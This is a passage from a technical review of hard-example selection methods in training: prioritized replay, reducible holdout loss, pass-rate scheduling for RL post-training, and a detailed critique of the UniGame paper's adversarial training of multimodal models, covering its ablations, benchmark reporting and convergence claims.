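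Schaul and colleagues raised $\beta$ gradually, from 0.4 to 1 in the version described here. They argued that bias matters little early in training, when the agent's behaviour is changing anyway, and more as it converges. At $\beta = 0.4$, the hard transition in this buffer would have about 2.6 times the influence of each easy one.

Prioritized replay beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%, DQN's median score rose from 48% to 106%. The gain was smaller for Double DQN, a stronger algorithm, whose median rose from 111% to 128% across 57 games.

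At full strength, the correction restores the average loss as the training target. OHEM has no correction, so it pushes training towards the worst cases, as a minimax objective does. This bias can be useful. In another experiment, Schaul and colleagues removed 99% of the training examples of the digits 0 to 4 but left the test set balanced. Prioritized sampling without any correction beat uniform sampling and came close to a baseline that gave the rare digits 100 times their normal weight.

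### Three causes of high loss

A high loss can have at least three causes. The model may have a weakness that it could learn to fix, such as failing to recognise a cat from behind. The label may be wrong, as when someone has labelled a clear photograph of a cat "dog". Or the task may be impossible, as with a photograph too blurred for anyone to identify the animal. Only examples of the first kind are worth training on, but they can't be identified from the loss alone.

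Prioritized replay has the same problem. If an action gives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then the game ends, the best prediction is 0.5. The error is always 0.5, so the transition keeps a high priority although the agent has nothing left to learn from it. Schaul and colleagues suggested setting priority by the change in a transition's error since its last replay. This did no better in preliminary tests, possibly because the games they used involve little randomness.

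Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, compared each loss with that of a second model. They trained the second model on a separate holdout set, so it had never seen the example in question. Their selection score, called the reducible holdout loss, is

$$\text{score} = L_{\text{current}}(x, y) - L_{\text{holdout}}(x, y).$$

If the second model also has a high loss, other data evidently doesn't help to predict the label. These invented losses show how the rule works:

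| Example | Current model's loss | Holdout model's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Learnable weakness | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Wrong label | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Impossible task | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

Selecting by highest loss would pick the mislabelled example, while the score ranks the example that exposes a weakness the model can learn to fix higher. The score doesn't distinguish mislabelled examples from impossible tasks, but training should avoid both.

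In their experiments, Mindermann and colleagues drew a large random batch at each step and trained on the top tenth. The results on CIFAR-10 show how badly wrong labels can damage selection by loss:

| Final accuracy | Highest loss | Random selection | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| 10% of labels randomised | 28% | 85% | 91% |

On Clothing-1M, a set of a million web images with many wrong labels, the method reached 72% accuracy, against 70% for random selection and 65% for selecting the highest-loss examples. The holdout model was only 62% accurate, but this was enough because even a poor model usually fails to predict randomly wrong labels.

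The main disadvantage is the extra computation. *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists three sources of it: training the holdout model, running it once over the whole training set, and scoring every candidate batch. When the method keeps one example in ten, scoring alone takes about three times as much computation as the update. On Clothing-1M, the method needed about 18 times fewer training steps than random selection, averaged over several networks. For the one network where Mindermann and colleagues counted all computation, the method used 2.7 times less than random selection.

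The rule may also suit self-challenging systems less well than these results suggest. Rare but learnable examples get low scores because the holdout set contains few examples like them. That is reasonable if the goal is average accuracy on ordinary data, but minimax training should focus on those rare weaknesses. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) applied the idea to replay buffers.

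### Pass rates and the learning signal

Useful problems are often easier to identify in language-model post-training, because sampling several answers to each problem already gives a pass rate. Under GRPO, the pass rate shows how much the answers differ in reward.

Suppose each answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $p$ be the pass rate. Before any rescaling, a correct answer has an advantage of $1 - p$ and a wrong one has $-p$. A share $p$ of the answers is correct and a share $1 - p$ is wrong, so the mean squared advantage is

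$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)\big[(1-p) + p\big] = p(1-p).$$

This is also the variance of the rewards. It peaks at a pass rate of 50% and vanishes at 0% and 100%. Here are three problems with eight answers each:

| Correct answers | Pass rate | Share wrong | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.11 |

If we treat the share of wrong answers as the loss and select the problem with the highest loss, we would select the one with no correct answers. GRPO gets no learning signal from that problem, so even the problem the model almost always solves would be a better choice.

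The size of this preference depends on the version of GRPO. The standard formula divides by the standard deviation, which makes the mean squared advantage 1 for every group with mixed results. The preference for the 4-of-8 problem over the 7-of-8 problem is then weaker but still present, because the average absolute advantage is 1 for the first and 0.66 for the second.

Selecting by variance removes many bad problems without a holdout model. If the answer key is wrong, the model will probably never match it, so the variance is zero. The same is true of most problems with contradictory conditions. But variance doesn't reliably show whether a problem is valid. A model that guesses on true-or-false questions will pass about half the time, which produces the maximum variance. A sound problem may also have a pass rate of zero because it is too hard for now, so discarding it permanently could lose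 a good example.

### Scheduling problems by pass rate

*Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (Fatemi, 2026) gives each problem a priority score of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's pass rate on it. At each step, the scheduler selects the highest-scoring problems, the model generates new answers to them, and the scheduler updates their scores. It stores problems and scores but not old answers. Problems with a pass rate of 0 or 1 go into separate pools, and the scheduler periodically retests a few of them in case the model has improved or regressed.

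Fatemi tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with 1,000 mathematics problems. Each of the 250 training steps used four problems and eight answers per problem. The model almost always scored higher with prioritized selection than with random selection on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

The evidence is preliminary, as Fatemi says. He did not repeat the experiment with different random seeds, and in slightly longer runs the prioritized model's performance fluctuated and seemed to level off. The scheduler also never selected more than 600 of the 1,000 problems. Each untried problem started with a score of 0.2, so problems with three, four or five correct answers out of eight, which score at least 0.23, were selected first. The scheduler chose one batch in eight at random, which wasn't enough to offset this. Starting every problem at an infinite score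 would guarantee that the model tries each one, but would require a full pass through the dataset.

Learning rates may need to change too, because prioritized problems produce larger updates. Fatemi found that standard GRPO settings could become unstable, and Schaul and colleagues had earlier cut their step size to a quarter.

### Returning to old failures

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Buffer Matters*, pay more attention to problems the model has failed. Their method, BAPO, builds each training batch from up to three sources:

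- **New problems** on which the model gets some answers right and some wrong.
- **Old failures**, which the current model answers again every five steps. A problem enters the batch if its pass rate has risen above one in eight but is still below 100%.
- **Stored answers** from the three most recent steps, on problems of intermediate difficulty, which fill any remaining space.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. DAPO, one of the comparison methods, is a variant of GRPO that keeps sampling until it has enough problems with mixed results:

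| Method | Average accuracy | Answers generated in training |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.9% | – |
| GRPO | 51.6% | 677,000 |
| DAPO | 54.2% | 1,921,000 |
| BAPO | 56.0% | 733,000 |

BAPO did slightly better than DAPO using well under half as many answers. It improved the model on 31% of the training problems that the model had initially failed in all eight attempts, compared with 19% for GRPO. The paper's abstract gives 40.7% for BAPO but no comparable figure for GRPO.

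Old failures seem to account for much of the gain. On Countdown, a number puzzle, BAPO's accuracy was 60.3%. Without old failures it fell to 47.8%, below GRPO's 49.4%, and without stored answers it fell to 51.6%. Removing either source also shrinks the training batches, which may explain part of each drop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, BAPO and DAPO tied on this puzzle at 68.1%, so the advantage in accuracy may not hold for larger models.

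### Stale scores and old answers

A stored score describes the model as it was when it last attempted the example. In prioritized replay, a transition with a low error might drop out of the buffer before the agent replays it again. Schaul and colleagues proposed a "staleness bonus" that raises the priority of transitions the agent hasn't replayed recently. Fatemi's periodic retests serve the same purpose.

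Old answers create a different problem, because the current model might no longer write them. They are "off-policy" data, meaning that a different version of the model produced them. The usual remedy is to multiply each answer's contribution by

$$\rho = \frac{\text{probability under the current model}}{\text{probability under the old model}}.$$

This correction differs from the one in prioritized replay, which adjusts for how often the algorithm selects an example. If the old model wrote an answer with probability 0.2 and the current model would write it with probability 0.01, the answer gets a weight of 0.05. An answer whose probability has risen from 0.02 to 0.2 gets a weight of 10. As the two models diverge, a few answers dominate the update.

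*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that $n$ stored answers are worth at most $n e^{-D}$ fresh ones, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the current model has moved from the old one. At $D = 1$, a hundred stored answers are worth at most 37 fresh ones, and at $D = 3$, at most 5.

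Assuming $D$ grows steadily with training, Ma and colleagues multiply each priority by $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, where $\Delta$ is the answer's age in training steps and $\tau$ sets the speed of decay. If priorities halve every ten steps, an answer's priority falls from 8 to 1 in 30 steps. They report that ordinary prioritized replay consistently made language models worse. With the decay, scores were higher than with no replay, by 46% on a search task and by 367% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. These gains are relative, so they can look large when the baseline is low.

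Schaul's bonus raises the priority of old material and Ma's decay lowers it, but the two don't conflict. An old problem stays usable because the current model can answer it again, whereas an old answer can't be refreshed this way. BAPO accordingly has the model write new answers to problems it failed earlier, but reuses stored answers for only three steps.

### Loss of diversity and forgetting

Always replaying the hardest examples can leave a model training on a small part of its data. Schaul and colleagues therefore sample transitions at random, weighted by priority, so that even the lowest-priority one can be selected. Removing overlapping regions in OHEM has a similar effect.

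A narrow preference for medium difficulty can also reduce diversity. Wan and colleagues compared two ways of filtering new problems for an 8-billion-parameter model. One favoured pass rates near 50%, and the other kept every problem the model solved on some attempts but not others. The model learned faster early on with the first filter but reached higher final accuracy with the second. They suspect that the first filter removed too many informative problems that were slightly easier or harder. The $p(1-p)$ score may therefore work better for excluding useless problems than for strictly ranking the rest.

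A model may also forget easy examples once it stops training on them. Fatemi's pool of solved problems is meant to catch this, but no problem entered the pool during his 250 steps, so his experiment did not test whether it works. Wan and colleagues followed 1,000 training problems through 471 steps of BAPO and found that few pass rates declined, so forgetting may be a minor concern while a model trains on one kind of problem. They did not check skills outside the training set, and replaying solved problems from that set might not preserve those skills.

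## UniGame: an image generator that challenges the same model's understanding

For image classifiers, a cap on pixel changes keeps each adversarial example close enough to the original photograph that its label still applies. *UniGame* (Su, Lu et al., 2025) instead caps the change to a model's internal representation of a photograph. The model's own image generator then turns the altered representation back into a picture, and the model trains on the pictures that lead it to wrong answers.

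UniGame works on unified multimodal models, which use an understanding branch to answer questions about images and a generation branch to create images. The two branches can disagree. For example, a model might correctly count three cups in a photograph but fail to draw three cups on request. Su and colleagues trace the problem to conflicting needs. Answering questions favours a compact representation that leaves out irrelevant detail, whereas generating images requires that detail. For instance, a model can ignore a carpet's pattern when asked whether a dog is in the room, but it needs the pattern to redraw the room.

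Earlier remedies trained the model to reconstruct images from its own representations, or rewarded it for good outputs. Su and colleagues argue that these methods only improve the model's behaviour on a fixed set of data, whereas a challenger can add new examples where the understanding branch is weak. Most of their experiments use the unified model Janus-Pro-7B.

### How UniGame makes a challenge

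Each training example has a photograph $x$, a question $q$ and a correct answer $a$. Take a photograph of a bathroom, with the question "How many toilets are there?" and the answer "One". UniGame turns it into a challenge as follows:

1. A frozen image encoder converts the photograph into visual tokens $z$, lists of numbers that the language model can process alongside words.
2. A small network called the perturber adds a shift $\delta$ to the tokens.
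3. The model's decoder $G$ renders the shifted tokens as a new picture, $\tilde{x} = G(z + \delta)$.
4. The encoder converts the new picture into tokens, and the understanding branch answers the original question.
5. The perturber's weights move in the direction that raises the loss on the original answer.

The shift must satisfy $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon_{\max}$, and the main experiments set $\varepsilon_{\max}$ to 0.02. Su and colleagues call the result a decoder-constrained perturbation because every challenge is a picture the decoder can produce. An attack that changes the tokens directly may create combinations of numbers that no picture would produce, and training on those may teach the model little about images.

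The perturber also differs from projected gradient descent, which starts a new search for every image. The perturber is a trained network, so it produces a shift in a single pass, and what it learns from one image can carry over to the next.

It has three layers and, by Su and colleagues' count, 2.1 million parameters. The first two layers process each token, and the third outputs a direction in which to move it. A single learnable number, shared by all the tokens, sets how far they move. Shifts this small can be lost to rounding in the low-precision arithmetic common in training. In the bfloat16 format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1. Su and colleagues therefore computed the perturbation and the losses in 32-bit precision and used bfloat16 for most of the rest.

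The paper is inconsistent about which tokens the perturber changes. In the main text and the appendix's description of the network, the perturber acts on visual tokens after the language model has processed them. But in the appendix's step-by-step algorithm, it acts on the encoder's output before that output reaches the language model. The encoder's output carries information only from the image, while tokens that have passed through the language model may also carry information from the question, which would let the perturber alter the toilets when the question is about toilets.

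### The two losses

The learner consists of the understanding branch's low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights added to the language model. Its loss is

$$L_U = \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[-\log p_U(a \mid z, q)\big] + \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{B}\big[-\log p_U(a \mid z, q)\big]$$

where $p_U$ is the probability that the understanding branch gives to an answer and $B$ is a hard-example buffer of stored pictures. The weight $\beta$ is 0.5. If the average loss is 0.4 on clean photographs and 1.8 on the buffer, then $L_U = 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3$. The clean term is there to stop the model from getting worse at ordinary images while it learns from the hard ones.

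The perturber maximises

$$L_C = \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[-\log p_U(a \mid \text{Enc}(\tilde{x}), q)\big] - \lambda \lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

which is the learner's loss on the new picture minus a penalty for large shifts. If the whole shift has a length of at most 0.02, then $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ is at most 0.0004, so the penalty hardly matters unless $\lambda$ is very large. In that case the budget does nearly all the limiting.

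With $\theta_U$ for the learner's weights and $\theta_C$ for the perturber's, Su and colleagues combine the losses in a minimax objective:

$$\min_{\theta_U} \max_{\theta_C} \; \big( L_U(\theta_U) + \lambda L_C(\theta_C; \theta_U) \big).$$

The training algorithm doesn't quite follow this formula. In the formula, the learner minimises the whole sum, including $L_C$, so it would train on every new challenge immediately. In the algorithm, the perturber takes a step to raise $L_C$ and then the learner takes a step to lower $L_U$ alone, so a challenge affects the learner only if it enters the buffer.

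This departure is sensible because it allows a filter between the two players. If the learner trained directly on $L_C$, it would also train on every picture the perturber had ruined. However, the two players now optimise different functions, so training need not settle at a solution of the stated minimax problem.

### The filter and the buffer

UniGame uses two tests to decide which pictures to store. One measures how hard the picture is for the current learner. The other checks that the picture still fits the question, using CLIP, a separate model that scores how well an image matches text.

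The main text and the appendix define the threshold $\tau$ differently. In the main text, it is the minimum cross-entropy loss a picture needs to count as hard, but in the appendix's algorithm it is the minimum CLIP similarity. A later part of the appendix uses $\tau$ as a hardness threshold again, but sets it to the 60th percentile of hardness in each batch of candidates. It also adds a CLIP-based term to the hardness score and requires a CLIP similarity of at least 0.6.

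Suppose a batch has five pictures with losses of 0.3, 0.8, 1.1, 1.9 and 2.4, and ignore the extra CLIP term. The 60th percentile lies 40% of the way from the third value to the fourth, so it is 1.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.42. With some invented CLIP similarities, the filter works like this:

| Picture | Loss | CLIP similarity | Hard enough? | Enters the buffer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.71 | No | No |
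| B | 0.8 | 0.66 | No | No |
| C | 1.1 | 0.74 | No | No |
| D | 1.9 | 0.68 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 2.4 | 0.52 | Yes | No |

Picture E is the hardest, but it fails the CLIP test. If its similarity were 0.6 or higher, both D and E would enter.

Because the threshold is relative, some examples will always count as hard. If the model improved until every loss was a tenth as large, the threshold would drop to 0.142, and D and E would still pass the hardness test. The model would give the correct answer on E a probability of about 79%, so examples that count as hard late in training may not be very difficult for it.

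The buffer holds up to 50 pictures, ranked by hardness. Su and colleagues kept it small because full-size images use a lot of memory, and they found no noticeable benefit from much larger buffers. They don't describe any rescoring of stored pictures. If there is none, a picture could keep a high rank after the learner has mastered it. Schaul's and Fatemi's replay methods try to address this problem of stale scores.

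The appendix to the version published at the CVPR 2026 conference, *UniGame* (2026), includes a sweep over the CLIP settings. The sweep measured accuracy on VQAv2, a large set of questions about everyday photographs, whose training portion also supplied the examples for UniGame. One setting was the similarity threshold and the other was the weight on the CLIP term:

| CLIP threshold | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
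|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No CLIP weight | 79.8% | 80.5% | 81.2% | 81.8% | 81.5% |
| Best CLIP weight | 80.1% | 82.4% | 82.9% | 83.4% | 82.6% |

The best threshold was 0.30, but the same appendix gives 0.6 as the standard setting. Since 0.6 is far outside the tested range, the two numbers may be on different scales. The appendix doesn't explain how to convert between them, so anyone trying to reproduce the method would have to guess.

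The sweep also suggests that the filter is essential. Without CLIP filtering, accuracy was 79.8%, barely above the 79.5% that Su and colleagues report for ordinary fine-tuning. The runs in the sweep probably included the buffer, since the best result equals that of the complete method. In a separate experiment, training on decoded pictures with neither a filter nor a buffer reached 81.5%. If the two experiments are comparable, adding a buffer without a filter lowered accuracy. That would make sense if the hardest pictures were often invalid. Selecting examples by highest loss similarly did badly in Mindermann and colleagues' experiments with wrong labels.

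### Does the stored answer stay correct?

The perturber's objective rewards it for making the original answer wrong. Suppose a shift causes the decoder to draw a second toilet in the bathroom. A model that correctly answers "Two" gets a high loss, because the stored answer is still "One". Training then moves the perturber's weights further in that direction, and the high loss makes the picture look like a useful hard example.

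CLIP is unlikely to catch this, because it compares the picture with the question, and "How many toilets are there?" fits a bathroom with two toilets as well as it fits a bathroom with one. *UniGame* prints four items from the buffer, and none of their questions contains the answer:

| Question | Stored answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the dog big? | No | Yes |
| How many toilets are there? | One | Zero |
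| What is the color of the train? | Green | Black |
| The color of the motorcycle? | Black | Grey |

If the train in the new picture is still green, the model has made a mistake worth correcting. But if the decoder has turned the train black, the model was right, and training will teach it an error. The loss is high in both cases, and CLIP would probably score the two pictures similarly.

Comparing the picture with a sentence that includes the answer, such as "a green train", would be a stricter check. But CLIP can fail even at this kind of matching, so a good match doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. *NaturalBench* (2024) is a benchmark of questions about pairs of similar photographs. To build it, researchers searched a captioned collection for pairs that CLIP and another model, BLIP-2, both matched wrongly, for instance by scoring a photograph higher with the other photograph's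 caption than with its own. They found about 2,000 pairs, and annotators discarded around 800 in which one caption could describe both photographs, leaving about 1,200. ChatGPT then wrote questions with different answers for the two photographs. Because the researchers were looking for failures, these numbers don't measure how often CLIP makes such mistakes.

The decoder is another reason for concern. Before UniGame training, Janus-Pro scored 0.59 out of 1 on the counting prompts in GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether generated images contain what the prompt requested. Redrawing a photograph from its visual tokens is a different task and may be easier, since the tokens contain more information than a short prompt. Still, a generator that often draws the wrong number of objects is risky to use for making counting questions.

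The budget gives less protection than a pixel budget because it limits only how far the tokens move, while the decoder determines how much the picture changes. In their theoretical analysis, Su and colleagues assume that the decoder magnifies distances by at most some factor $M$, so a shift of 0.02 could change the picture by up to $0.02M$. They don't estimate $M$, so we can't tell whether that is enough to add a toilet. Even with no shift, the decoder redraws the whole photograph, which may introduce errors.

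People could check the answers directly. For NaturalBench, two annotators looked at each image and chose one of two candidate answers or "Unanswerable", and the researchers kept a question only if both chose the correct answer. Checking this way at every training step would be much too slow, but one person could inspect a buffer of 50 pictures in a few minutes. Su and colleagues report no such audit, so the share of wrong answers in the buffer is unknown.

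### What each component contributes

The most informative experiment adds UniGame's components one at a time. Each adversarial method had the same budget of 0.02, the same update schedule and 16,000 training steps, and the score is accuracy on VQAv2:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.5% |
| Random noise added to tokens | 78.5% |
| Adversarial shift of tokens | 78.9% |
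| Adversarial shift, with a limit on token drift | 79.6% |
| Adversarial shift, with that limit and a buffer | 80.2% |
| Decoded pictures only | 81.5% |
| Decoded pictures, with a limit on drift in image features | 82.2% |
| Decoded pictures, with CLIP | 82.7% |
| Decoded pictures, with CLIP and a buffer | 83.4% |

Su and colleagues compare the 81.5% accuracy from decoding alone with the 80.2% from the best token-only attack. This understates the benefit of decoding, because the token-only attack also used a drift limit and a buffer. Decoding raises accuracy by 2.6 points both without those additions (from 78.9% to 81.5%) and when both methods use a drift limit (from 79.6% to 82.2%).

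The CLIP filter adds another 1.2 points and the buffer 0.7. The buffer adds a similar amount, 0.6 points, to the token-only attack. So replaying hard examples seems to help, but it accounts for less than a fifth of the total gain of 3.9 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

The table lacks a run with decoded pictures and no adversary. The decoder could redraw the training photographs with a zero or random shift, and the learner could train on those. This comparison is needed because some of the gain from decoding may come from extra variety in the training images, whether or not the perturber finds real weaknesses. The random-noise run can't test this, since it never passed through the decoder.

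Su and colleagues also report no repeated runs or error bars, so it is hard to know how much these scores would vary if the training were repeated with different random seeds. The choice of test questions adds a standard error of only about 0.12 points, since VQAv2 has about 104,000 of them. In one preliminary experiment, random noise in the tokens raised accuracy by about a point, from 74.5% to 75.6%, whereas in the table, noise lowers accuracy by a point. The set-ups evidently differed, but effects of this size may not be stable, and the 0.7 points from the buffer could be either a real effect or luck.

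The 83.4% is also the best score from the sweeps over CLIP settings and learning rates. Choosing the best of many runs tends to inflate a result, and the paper doesn't describe a comparable search for the fine-tuning baseline.

### Effects on other benchmarks

UniGame also improved on ordinary fine-tuning in the other tests of understanding:

| Benchmark | Janus-Pro | Fine-tuned | UniGame |
|---|---|---|---|
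| VQAv2 (everyday photographs) | 78.2 | 79.5 | 83.4 |
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 41.0 | 41.2 | 43.8 |
| MMBench (multiple choice) | 79.2 | 79.5 | 83.2 |
| POPE (objects that aren't there) | 87.4 | 87.6 | 89.6 |

These gains are more impressive than the one on VQAv2 because the training questions came from VQAv2, not from the other three benchmarks. Fine-tuning hardly changed the scores on those three.

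UniGame barely improved image generation. It raised the overall GenEval score from 0.80 to 0.82, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.81. GenEval has 553 prompts, so if each counted once, the standard error would be about 0.016, which is larger than UniGame's 0.01 lead over fine-tuning. The small gain is unsurprising, since UniGame has no term that rewards good images. RecA, which trains the model to reconstruct images, scored 0.86, but with a different base model.

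Su and colleagues present the main result as an improvement in consistency between the two branches. Their consistency score combines two benchmarks:

$$\text{score} = 0.6 \times \text{UnifiedBench} + 0.4 \times (100 \times \text{WISE}).$$

For UnifiedBench, the model describes an image in words, draws a new image from that description, and is scored on how closely the new image matches the original. This tests both branches together. For WISE, the model draws images from prompts that require world knowledge, and another model judges the results. Janus-Pro's consistency score rose 4.66 points, from 63.66 to 68.32. UnifiedBench rose from 82.77 to 85.20, contributing 1.46 points of that gain, and WISE rose from 0.35 to 0.43, contributing the other 3.2.

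More than two thirds of the "consistency" gain therefore comes from WISE, which tests only image generation. WISE measures consistency only in the loose sense that the image should match the prompt. The UnifiedBench gain is better evidence that the branches now work together more closely, but that test used only 100 images.

The WISE result is also hard to reconcile with GenEval, where the improvement was tiny. UniGame may have mainly improved how the shared language model interprets difficult prompts, which would matter more on WISE. Random variation between runs could also explain the difference.

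### Which NaturalBench score?

Su and colleagues tested robustness on AdVQA and NaturalBench. AdVQA contains questions that people wrote to defeat question-answering models. On this benchmark, Janus-Pro's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 40.4% after UniGame training, compared with 36.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. On NaturalBench, its accuracy rose from 73.8% to 78.6% after UniGame training, compared with 73.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

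UniGame describes the NaturalBench figures as group accuracy. Each group in that benchmark has two questions and two photographs, and the right answer to each question depends on the photograph. A group counts as correct only if the model answers all four question-photograph pairs correctly. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions is right half the time, but it gets all four right only one time in 16, or about 6%. A model that was right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the groups right.

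The figures are almost certainly not group accuracy. *NaturalBench* reports these scores for other models:

| Model | Plain accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 71.7% | 19.3% |
| InternVL2-8B | 74.0% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 76.7% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 79.9% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% |
| Humans | 97.5% | 92.1% |

If 73.8% were group accuracy, Janus-Pro would have beaten o3 by almost 19 points before any UniGame training. As plain accuracy, 73.8% is about what one would expect from a model of its size. In that case, UniGame would have raised plain accuracy by 4.8 points. Judging by other models with similar plain scores, group accuracy may have risen from about 23% to about 33%. That would be a substantial improvement, but the model would still fail about two thirds of the groups.

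NaturalBench consists of ordinary photographs with questions that humans find easy, although Su and colleagues treat it as a test of unusual conditions such as poor lighting and occlusion. It is hard for models partly because they tend to give the same answer to a question whichever photograph it is paired with. When the NaturalBench researchers adjusted DeepSeek-VL-7B's decision threshold within each group to prevent this, its group accuracy rose from 19.4% to 54.8%. The adjustment uses information about the groups that a model wouldn't normally have, but it shows how much the bias matters. UniGame may have improved the model's visual understanding, or it may have partly corrected a bias towards answering "yes". An analysis of the model's errors could distinguish these explanations.

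Neither benchmark tests the model against the type of attack it trained on. Su and colleagues report no equivalent of the PGD test that showed FGSM-trained classifiers were still vulnerable, such as a stronger attack on the visual tokens or decoded pictures. UniGame's results on AdVQA and NaturalBench are therefore evidence of better question answering, but they provide little evidence of how well it would withstand deliberate manipulation of its input.

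### Other models

Su and colleagues tried UniGame on several other systems to test whether it depends on Janus-Pro. Consistency rose by 2.5 points for BLIP-3o, which generates images by diffusion, and by 2.2 points for Chameleon, which generates them token by token. Both used only 40% of the VQAv2 training data.

Two test systems that the researchers built gained more. One, based on the Qwen2.5-VL model, rose from 60.4 to 66.4. The other rose from 28.9 to 53.2, but adversarial training may have had little to do with this gain. Its language model, GPT-OSS, was designed for text, so the researchers had to add a small trainable network to connect it to the image encoder. A model that has only just been connected to an image encoder could improve a lot from almost any training on images.

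*UniGame* also reports a 5,000-step run, which took about 10 GPU-hours, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained with RecA. MMMU rose from 35.7 to 36.2 and UnifiedBench from 66.94 to 68.21, while GenEval stayed at 0.86. The paper doesn't compare this run with 5,000 extra steps of ordinary fine-tuning, which might have produced some of the same gain. *TorchUMM* (2026), a codebase for training and evaluating many unified models under one set of protocols, should make such comparisons easier.

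### Balancing the two players

The learner has far more trainable weights than the perturber, and Su and colleagues found that the learner could dominate the game. If that happens, the perturber can't find new weaknesses fast enough, and the learner gains little from its challenges. To restore the balance, they set the perturber's learning rate to 0.005 and the learner's to 0.00002. Their optimiser, AdamW, rescales each weight's gradient, so the learning rate largely determines how far a weight moves, and a typical perturber weight moves roughly 250 times as far per update as a learner weight.

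They chose the ratio by comparing nine pairs of learning rates. Three of them show the pattern:

| Ratio | Perturber's rate | Learner's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0016 | 0.000063 |
| 250 | 0.005 | 0.00002 |
| 809 | 0.0089 | 0.000011 |

As one rate rises, the other falls, and their product stays at about one ten-millionth in all nine pairs. The sweep therefore can't show that the effect comes from the ratio itself. Perhaps 0.00002 is simply a good learning rate for the learner, and the perturber would work equally well at half or twice its rate. Separating these explanations would require varying one rate while holding the other fixed.

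An overly strong perturber also causes problems. When it trained for too long before the learner responded, it soon fooled the learner almost every time. The learner then caught up quickly, and the two began to oscillate. When the perturber overpowered the learner, the decoded pictures became unrealistic and accuracy on clean photographs fell. Su and colleagues therefore recommend short turns.

The budget requires a similar compromise. UniGame tried six values from 0.005 to 0.10 and settled on 0.02. At 0.005, the gain on NaturalBench was only 1.7 points, compared with 4.8 in the main experiment, presumably because the shifts were too small to expose many weaknesses.

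Even in the best run, the two players took turns dominating the objective, which Su and colleagues call a "stable tug-of-war". This is better than a collapse in which one side wins permanently, but it doesn't show that the players are approaching a solution, since they can also cycle without getting any closer to one.

Su and colleagues also plot the losses over 5,000 steps and find that the loss on buffered pictures stays above the loss on clean photographs and on other adversarial pictures. They take this to mean that UniGame keeps finding new pictures that are hard for the current model. That is possible, but the filter selects pictures with high loss, so a gap would appear even if the perturber had stopped improving. Pictures stored with wrong answers would also produce a gap, because a model that answers correctly would keep getting a high loss on them.

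### Does the theory explain the results?

In the appendix, Su and colleagues argue that the game should converge, based on an analysis of an idealised version of UniGame. They do not claim a full proof for the real network. They claim that there is a point where both players' gradients are zero, and that gradient steps with small enough learning rates will end up near such a point. They assume that the loss is smooth, that the weights stay within a closed, bounded and convex region, and that the objective is concave in the perturber's weights near the points of interest.

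Concavity is the most doubtful of these assumptions. It means the perturber's objective is shaped like a single hill, at least locally, so climbing from any nearby point leads towards the top. The perturber's weights affect the loss through its own three layers as well as the decoder, the encoder and the language model. A function with that many nonlinear steps will usually have ridges, valleys and separate peaks. Su and colleagues provide no measurements suggesting that the objective is concave around the points their training reaches.

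Nor does a bounded region guarantee a point of zero gradient. Suppose two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, with the objective

$$L(x, y) = x + y$$

where one player chooses $x$ to minimise $L$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. The solution is clearly $x = 0$ and $y = 1$. But the slope in each direction is 1 there, as it is everywhere else, so no point has zero gradient. The function is smooth and concave in $y$, and the region is closed, bounded and convex. The players stop only because they have reached the edge.

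UniGame's perturber may well stop at the edge of its allowed range too. In another part of the appendix, Su and colleagues approximate the worst perturbation and find that it uses the entire budget of 0.02. A larger perturbation would raise the loss further.

The convergence claim also has a counterexample. In the game $f(x, y) = xy$, players who take turns updating circle the solution, however small their steps. Yet the game meets all the assumptions if we restrict both players to a bounded square, since an objective that is linear in $y$ counts as concave. Convergence therefore requires another condition, which the appendix doesn't include.

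To explain the gains in robustness, Su and colleagues derive a gradient penalty like the one for image classifiers, which makes the learner less sensitive to small changes in its tokens. But their derivation adds the shift directly to the tokens and leaves out the decoder, so it describes the token-only attack. Training with that attack scored 78.9% on VQAv2, slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty is therefore unlikely to be the main reason UniGame works.

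They also claim that the perturbations expand the range of pictures the model trains on, which they call manifold expansion. If $D$ is the set of shifts within the budget, the formal statement is

$$\text{supp}\big(G(z + D)\big) \supseteq \text{supp}\big(G(z)\big)$$

meaning that the pictures the decoder can produce with a shift include those it can produce without one. This is true, but only because a shift of zero is within the budget. It would hold for any decoder, including one that drew nothing but static. The appendix adds that the expansion goes towards regions where the learner is fragile, but the inclusion doesn't imply this, since $D$ contains shifts in every direction.

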